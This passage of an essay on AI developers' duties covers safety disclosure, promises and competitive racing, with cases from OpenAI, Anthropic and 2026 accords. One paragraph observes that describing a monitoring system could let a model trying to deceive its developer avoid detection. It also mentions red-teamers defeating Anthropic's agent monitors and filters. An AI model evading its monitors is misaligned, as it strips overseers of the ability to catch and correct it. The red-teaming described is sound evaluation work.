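| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's strength, including their own. When µ is 2 and two teams are bitter rivals, the risk rises if each team learns its own strength, and rises again if they also learn each other's. But the last row shows that knowing every team's strength can be safer than knowing only one's own when the teams are less hostile and strength matters less. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own strength and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team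 is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### What the race model implies about disclosure

The model gives a developer some reason to be careful about sharing information that shows who is ahead, such as test results for an unreleased AI system or the size of its next training run. It gives no reason to withhold a warning about a flaw, because the warning would reveal little to a rival about the developer's strength.

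Sharing safety methods should make the race safer. If a method halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the team's score becomes c − s/2. This has the same effect as doubling µ, because strength then counts twice as much relative to caution. If both teams in the table's first row adopt the method, they move to the second row. The risk falls from 50% to zero if they know nothing, and from 67% to 33% or 42% if they know more.

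Even for news about capability, the case for secrecy is limited. Rivals already learn a lot from each AI system a developer releases, so no developer can choose the scenario in which teams know nothing about each other. The theoretical model also leaves out governments and customers, who may use the same news to make a developer more careful.

Secrecy can make rivals trust one another less, as Armstrong and colleagues admit. Two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 1 that know only their own strength face a 67% risk. If they tell each other everything, the risk falls to 42% if this halves their enmity, but stays at 67% if it does nothing for trust. A developer that keeps its capabilities secret to avoid a race should therefore have some reason to think openness would not build trust.

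### When any one developer can publish

Suppose five developers independently make the same dangerous discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides in good faith but has a 20% chance of wrongly choosing to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten developers, it is 89%.

When many people can each take a step that nobody can undo, whoever is most optimistic about it can decide for everyone, even if all of them mean well and most of them judge correctly. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

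One remedy is to consult the other developers first and follow the majority. If the five developers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is only about 6%. Giving every developer a veto would go too far, because the most pessimistic one would then decide. If a discovery were well worth publishing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one developer would mistakenly veto it.

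The 6% figure is too optimistic because developers with similar training and commercial interests will often make the same mistake. They might also vote to hide something that embarrasses them all. If a developer can't consult anyone, it can at least consider why others who probably know the same thing have stayed silent.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which developers sometimes make, that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise each group could excuse itself by pointing to the others, much as developers do when they say that someone else would build a dangerous model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe do, however, take into account whether attackers would soon discover the information for themselves.

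The curse does not justify failing to warn the owner of a flawed system. If a private warning is mistaken, the owner loses a few hours checking it, and the developer can correct it the next day.

### Choosing who should know

These arguments suggest that a developer should share a piece of safety information with a particular group if doing so would improve defence more than it would increase misuse and racing combined.

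For example, suppose a developer finds a serious weakness in a kind of safeguard that most companies use. It could tell a group of vetted labs that have agreed to keep such findings confidential, or it could tell everyone. The numbers below are invented and represent units of expected harm prevented or caused.

| Who learns what | Gain in defence | Added misuse | Added racing | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
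| Vetted labs get full details | 40 | 5 | 2 | +33 |
| Everyone gets full details | 45 | 60 | 2 | −17 |
| Vetted labs get full details and everyone gets a short notice | 43 | 7 | 2 | +34 |

Full publication would be a mistake. It adds only 5 to the gain from telling the labs, because the labs do most of the defensive work, while it adds 55 to misuse. But the danger of publication is no reason to keep the weakness from the labs. The developer still has a duty to protect people, which it now has to meet by telling the labs instead of the public. If it tells nobody, it gives up a benefit of 33 to avoid a harm that it could also have avoided by telling only the labs.

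The short notice might say that the weakness exists, which products it affects and when to expect a repair. It helps a hospital decide whether to switch off an AI assistant for a week. Whether the notice is worth the extra misuse depends on the discovery, since a skilled attacker can exploit some weaknesses from the general idea alone.

The vetted group can also become too large. Suppose the figures for the labs assume that nobody leaks, and that a leak would have the same result as full publication. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of ten leaks is 18%, and the expected benefit falls from 33 to about 24. With a hundred recipients the chance is 87%, and the developer would do better to tell none of them. With these numbers, sharing is better than telling no one only up to about 53 recipients.

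Sharing safety information with only a small group raises a problem of fairness, because the companies outside it may need the information most. A careless start-up or a laboratory in a hostile country may run the same weak safeguard, and its accidents would hurt people everywhere. The developer could send such a company the fix without explaining the attack, or ask a government body to warn it.

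Somebody also has to set up the group that will receive withheld details before it is needed. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two journals leave out important details from studies of how bird flu might spread more easily, and that only scientists with a good reason should receive them. The board reversed itself the next year, partly because the researchers had revised their papers and partly because officials had found no workable way to give the full versions to some scientists and not others. AI developers are better placed, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to exchange information about flaws and threats.

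### Models that developers use internally

Developers increasingly use their strongest models for their own research, sometimes well before they sell them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, say a developer should reveal what these models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards it has, and who inside the company controls them.

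Charnock and colleagues accept that some disclosures could speed up a race. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of compute to internal use, its competitors may rush to automate their own research. They therefore suggest giving the public a summary or a relative figure, and sending the exact amounts to regulators or to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement. They note that Anthropic has already reported that using its Mythos Preview model made its staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders can use a figure like this to see how fast the work is changing, but rivals may also learn from it that they are behind.

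Some safeguards are safer to disclose than others. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to be honest without showing anyone how to attack the model. Describing its monitoring system in detail is riskier, because an attacker, or a model trying to deceive the company, could use the description to avoid detection.

Developers already let some outsiders see such details. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American governments' AI testing institutes access to unpublished versions of their misuse filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. A developer that calls its safeguards too sensitive for any outsider to examine has to explain why it can't do what these companies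 did.

For companies worried about the burden, Charnock and colleagues choose four disclosures to put first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards the internal models have;
- how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Charnock and colleagues want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. The race model supports treating the second item, the gap between a company's internal and public models, with more caution than the others, because announcing a large gap would tell rivals how far ahead the company is. Charnock and colleagues think the added risk of a race is minimal compared with the benefits of oversight. They may be right, but regulators could receive this item in full while the public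 gets a broad description.

Outsiders may also be unable to check what a company reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written statement can later be used against them. That seems optimistic when telling the truth would delay a valuable model. Giving evaluators access is a better answer. In May 2026, METR published a review for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models.

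### Separating public from commercial reasons

Bostrom's word "hazard" covers both a criminal learning how to defeat a safeguard, which harms the public, and a rival learning a profitable training technique, which harms the company but may well benefit the public. A company can therefore easily describe a threat to its profits as a safety concern without quite lying.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would give the information to someone who can keep a secret and doesn't compete with it, such as a government testing institute. A company worried about criminals has little reason to refuse. If it does refuse, it is probably protecting its profits or its reputation. (It may still have a fair objection to a particular institute, for instance one with poor security.)

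The danger from a flaw ends, or at least shrinks, once everyone affected has repaired it, but the commercial value of a technique may last for years. A developer that withholds information to protect the public should therefore say what must happen before it will publish. If it still wants secrecy after the repairs are finished, it has to rely on its ownership of the method, which is a separate argument with its own limits.

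It is harder to say whether a developer may withhold findings because they are embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that must publish every bad finding may stop looking for them. Confidential reviews can reduce this problem and are reasonable for early or doubtful results. But embarrassment does not justify hiding a confirmed danger from the people it threatens, just as a restaurant may not conceal food poisoning to protect its reputation.

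Too much secrecy also deprives governments of evidence they need to make good rules. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. A developer that keeps its evidence from regulators makes this dilemma worse, and has a weak case if it then complains that their rules are badly informed.

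A developer is a poor final judge of whether its own secrecy is justified because, although it knows the most about the danger, it also has the most to gain from keeping quiet. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to secrets is many insiders' main source of power.

Governments are not neutral either, because they sometimes want to exploit flaws themselves. America's National Security Agency reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years before it told Microsoft. Its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in 2017 criminals used it in an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

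The best judge of whether a developer should withhold safety information is probably a technical body that neither sells AI models nor carries out cyberattacks. The developer would send this body the full details and its reasons for withholding them from others, and the body could require wider sharing. Because the review takes time, the developer should first warn the owner of a dangerous system, and ask the body only whether to tell anyone else.

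## Do promises bind a developer, and does the duty lapse when rivals do less?

An imperfect duty to help leaves a developer free to choose how much to do, when and for whom, and a promise can settle all three. Suppose a developer ought to support outside safety research in some way but has not chosen a recipient. No university group can demand money from it. If it then signs a letter promising one group $5 million a year for three years, that group can demand $5 million next year, and the developer may not give the money to another group instead. The letter does not reduce the testing that the developer owes on its own models.

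### Who can claim on a public promise?

In Scanlon's account, breaking a promise is wrong because the promisor deliberately gave someone an assurance he knew that person wanted. He must then do what he said unless that person releases him or he has a special justification. David Hume, and later Rawls, instead explained promises by the social practice of promising, which benefits everyone who takes part. On their view, a promise-breaker takes advantage of a practice that others keep up.

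A letter to a university group has an obvious recipient, but a public announcement may reach millions of people, none of whom can release the developer on behalf of the rest. Some of them still have a definite claim, such as an engineer who leaves a good job because the company announced that her new team would have plenty of computers. Officials who put off regulation in return for a pledge can demand, on the public's behalf, that the company keep it. Everyone else has the weaker complaint that the company won their trust with an assurance it did not honour.

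Companies often announce plans rather than promises. Saying "We plan to spend $1 billion" doesn't give anyone a right to that spending. But Scanlon thinks that someone who leads others to rely on his plans must take reasonable steps to prevent losses from that reliance, for example by telling them promptly when the plans change. A developer that quietly drops a plan can therefore wrong people who relied on it, even though it promised them nothing.

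### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out, within four years, how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over those four years.

This promise is much more definite than a general duty to support safety research, but it could cover only a small share of the compute OpenAI later uses. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. Its promise would then cover 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI later used 500 units in a single year, those 5 units would be 1% of that year's total. OpenAI did not promise to spread the compute evenly, so it could also leave most of it until the fourth year.

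Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team never got close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

That summer, American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. He did not say how much the company had used for safety so far.

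Kwon was partly right. Compute used outside Sutskever and Leike's team could count, because the original announcement said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But that compute had to go to work on controlling superintelligent AI. "Safety" is much broader, and would include a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people, which wouldn't help control superintelligent AI at all. Kwon also left out the words "secured to date". If he meant 20% of all of OpenAI's compute, he described a far larger commitment than the original.

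The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver. Outsiders can't judge its progress unless it reports what it has spent and on what. The researchers who joined the team because of the promised compute probably have the strongest complaint, since OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. A company sets aside a fixed share of compute so that other teams can't take it when chips are scarce, so OpenAI could not easily excuse a shortfall by saying that demand for its products left it short of chips.

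### The White House commitments of 2023

In the same month, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

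The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The results for information sharing varied a great deal:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | 100% |
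| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |

All 16 companies passed the third indicator because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members used it to tell one another about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the second indicator, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

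A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because most of them did not require companies to publish evidence. A company might well share a warning with officials without disclosing it publicly. But the pledge then gives the public little assurance, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept it.

High scores are also weak evidence that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. The companies had committed only "generally" to advancing AI safety research, with no amount or date. This promise hardly narrows the imperfect duty they may already have had.

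### "May" and "will" in safety frameworks

Many developers have since published longer documents, called frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

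These are low marks against a demanding standard, and AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop such practices. But a company could score 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, and at least one developer has already accepted each of those commitments.

Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. The verb determines whether a company has made a promise. A company that writes "we will pause if a test shows X" breaks its word if it continues after that result, but one that writes "we may consider pausing" can never break its word, because it can briefly consider a pause and then continue.

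Some of this wording matters legally under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. The law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because writing "may" instead of "will" lowers their risk of a fine. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would partly solve this.

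### Must a developer make up for idle rivals?

Developers often explain their vague or conditional commitments by pointing to competitors. Suppose six equal developers each owe $1 billion toward $6 billion of general safety research, and three refuse to pay.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help others is a shared project, and that it should not require more of each person because others fail to do their part. On his view, the three willing developers still owe $1 billion each, and half of the research goes unfunded. On the opposing view, they must also cover the missing shares, paying $2 billion each if they can afford it.

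Murphy's view seems fair among developers, but it looks bad in an emergency. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, few people would say that you may save one child and leave the other because you have done your half. In a 2014 paper, Anja Karnein defended a duty to take up the slack when others don't help. She argued that the unfairness is between the people who should help, so the victims shouldn't have to bear it, and that the willing helpers can ask the shirkers to repay them later.

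Karnein is persuasive about urgent rescues, such as sending a warning that a rival should have sent and didn't. It is less clear that a developer must pay the share of everyone who refuses to fund ten years of research, because its bill could double repeatedly and rivals would learn that they can leave the cost to others. In that case, the developer probably owes its own share and a serious effort to get the others to pay theirs.

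Both views require a developer to pay at least its share even if its rivals pay nothing. Murphy keeps the amount at $1 billion, and the opposing view raises it. Both views cover only the duty to help. A developer also owes precautions on its own models, and that duty doesn't shrink when rivals skip theirs.

### Fair play among competitors

One kind of duty does depend on what rivals do. H. L. A. Hart argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that when people restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. Rawls called this the duty of fair play, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he limited it to schemes that are just and whose benefits a person has willingly accepted. The requirement of willing acceptance answers Nozick's complaint about neighbours who provide entertainment and then demand a day's work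 for it.

Suppose six developers agree to tell one another about flaws in their safeguards. One reads every warning and repairs its own models but never sends a warning. It wrongs the other five because it has accepted the benefits of their openness. If the other five stop sending warnings, the scheme ends and the sixth no longer owes them anything under this principle.

But the people who might get hurt were never members of the scheme, so they lose no claim to protection when it collapses. If the sixth developer then finds that a rival's model will explain how to build a weapon, it must still warn the rival to protect the public.

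### Costlier or pointless?

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who keeps to the rules of peace when nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others". He concluded that we must always want such rules to hold, but need to act on them only when we have enough security. Developers make a similar argument about pausing. It combines two claims that need different answers. One is that a developer can lose more by pausing if a rival refuses to pause, and the other is that the rival's refusal can make the pause useless.

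Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $1 billion if everyone paused and $5 billion if it paused alone, because customers would leave. If its model is not safe enough to release, the higher cost does not excuse releasing it, because a hospital that the model might attack has the same complaint whether or not rivals pause. If the pause is help beyond what the developer owes, the extra $4 billion is a good reason not to pause, because a duty of rescue requires only moderate sacrifice.

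For the second claim, suppose the developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster over the next year and its rival's model has a 2% chance, so the total risk is about 3%. If the developer pauses and the rival changes nothing, the total risk falls to 2%.

| What happens after the developer pauses | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2% | About 3% |
| Rival carries on unchanged | 2% | 2% |
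| Rival gains customers and hurries | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Rival becomes much more reckless | 3% | 3% |

The pause is pointless only in the last row, so a developer can't justify calling a pause pointless just by showing that its rivals would continue. It also has to give some reason to think that its absence would increase the danger from those rivals by as much as its own model adds.

### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

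Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, Anthropic would pause training or release of stronger models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small.

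Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception close to the general rule. Anthropic no longer promised to hold back on its own. It said it would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It separated what it would do regardless of other developers from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

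Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. It also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety. These claims that a lone pause would be pointless or even harmful are the right kind to make, but Anthropic did not estimate how much more dangerous its rivals would become.

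Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. If all six developers adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would pause at any time, because two companies can't both have a significant lead, and in a close race none would pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards across the industry could weaken together.

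A lead affects how much a developer gives up by pausing, and perhaps how much influence it keeps, but a pause can reduce risk without one. In the example above, the developer removes a third of the danger by pausing even if it is in second place. Anthropic's condition is therefore easier to defend when applied to slowing research in general than when used to justify going ahead with a particular model whose safeguards fall short.

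It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke a promise. It had reserved the right to revise the policy from the start, and it announced the change openly, so it met Scanlon's requirement to warn people who relied on it. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might race, and a promise to pause mattered mainly if pausing would set the company back. Employees who joined because of that promise have reason to feel let down.

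In November 2026 Anthropic held back without waiting for other developers. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable.

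The staff moves are safety investment in the ordinary sense, and the delay suggests that a company can pause briefly even if its rivals don't. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A rival willing to slow down if Anthropic did would have to take Anthropic's word that it had.

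### Embedded evaluators

Rawls described an assurance problem, in which people who are willing to do their part may hold back because they can't be sure that others will do theirs. To solve it, developers need a way to check on each other without learning each other's secrets.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could do this. Amodei wants them to have nearly the same access as employees. The blogger Brittney Ball (2026) highlights his reason in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator could confirm to rivals that a company had kept its 14-day rule, or used a stated share of its compute for safety, without revealing anything else.

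This assurance depends on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to admit evaluators, so either company can narrow the evaluators' access when it becomes inconvenient. Evaluators also can't make a company spend more on safety, even if they can report that it spends 2%.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of September 2026 provides for controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

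On 3 December, officials and the six companies made the accord more definite by setting dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January. With these deadlines, it will be possible to say in February whether a company has kept its word, at least on the auditor. A company could miss the board review without clearly breaking its promise, because it agreed only to aim for it.

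If the companies comply, this would be a real change for some of the industry, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for involving internal auditors. But an auditor whom a company hires and pays may not want to disappoint it. The accord also sets no amount for safety research. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate their efforts through the Frontier Model Forum. That could help them share information, but none of the reported terms requires a company to send a warning.

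### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set up their own standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, and said it would need substantial funding, most of which would probably have to come from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei's September essay.

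By late September they had tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported this). It was still a plan in early December, with no reliable report of a launch by the 4th. Claims that the group already exists seem to mistake the plan for a launch.

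*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

The new authority would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel members, and a government agency has to approve its rules. By contrast, a frontier developer could apparently stay out of the new authority or leave it, and nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules. The authority would therefore give little assurance about the developers that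 worry the others most.

### Do these devices cover spending or sharing?

A fourth arrangement, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", deals with sharing more directly. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in signing it in November 2026. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, signatories agreed to give early warnings, disclose their models' risks and limitations, and allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

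| Device | Safety spending | Sharing of safety information | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Can check a company's figures; set no minimum | A few outsiders see inside the company | Voluntary; Anthropic and OpenAI have committed |
| White House accord | Requires an internal team and an auditor; no amount for research | Coordination through the Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December |
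| Paris call | None reported | Early warnings and disclosure of risks | Signed by some developers; no known enforcement |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Industry would probably fund the body; no research minimum reported | Standards for reporting incidents | Not launched |

None of the four sets a minimum for safety research or requires a developer to share its safety methods with rivals. They mostly help with checking that each company tests and controls its models. This checking matters more to people who live with the risk, but a developer could comply with all four and contribute nothing to general research.

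Amodei does not think voluntary schemes are enough. He wrote in his second essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, along with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to build the next one. Such a law would remove most of the excuse that rivals do less, because a developer would no longer lose customers to them by complying.

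David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. The worry is fair for rules that cover every AI company, but Amodei's principles apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which are seldom small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects instead that an American law would cover too few developers, since it would not bind Chinese ones. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

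If Lifland is right, American developers will keep facing some rivals that do less. They could reasonably refuse to pause alone for years. But the lack of an international agreement would not excuse a company for skipping a test, keeping quiet about a flaw or withholding compute it had promised its own researchers, because testing, disclosing flaws and providing that compute are worth doing whatever a Chinese laboratory does.
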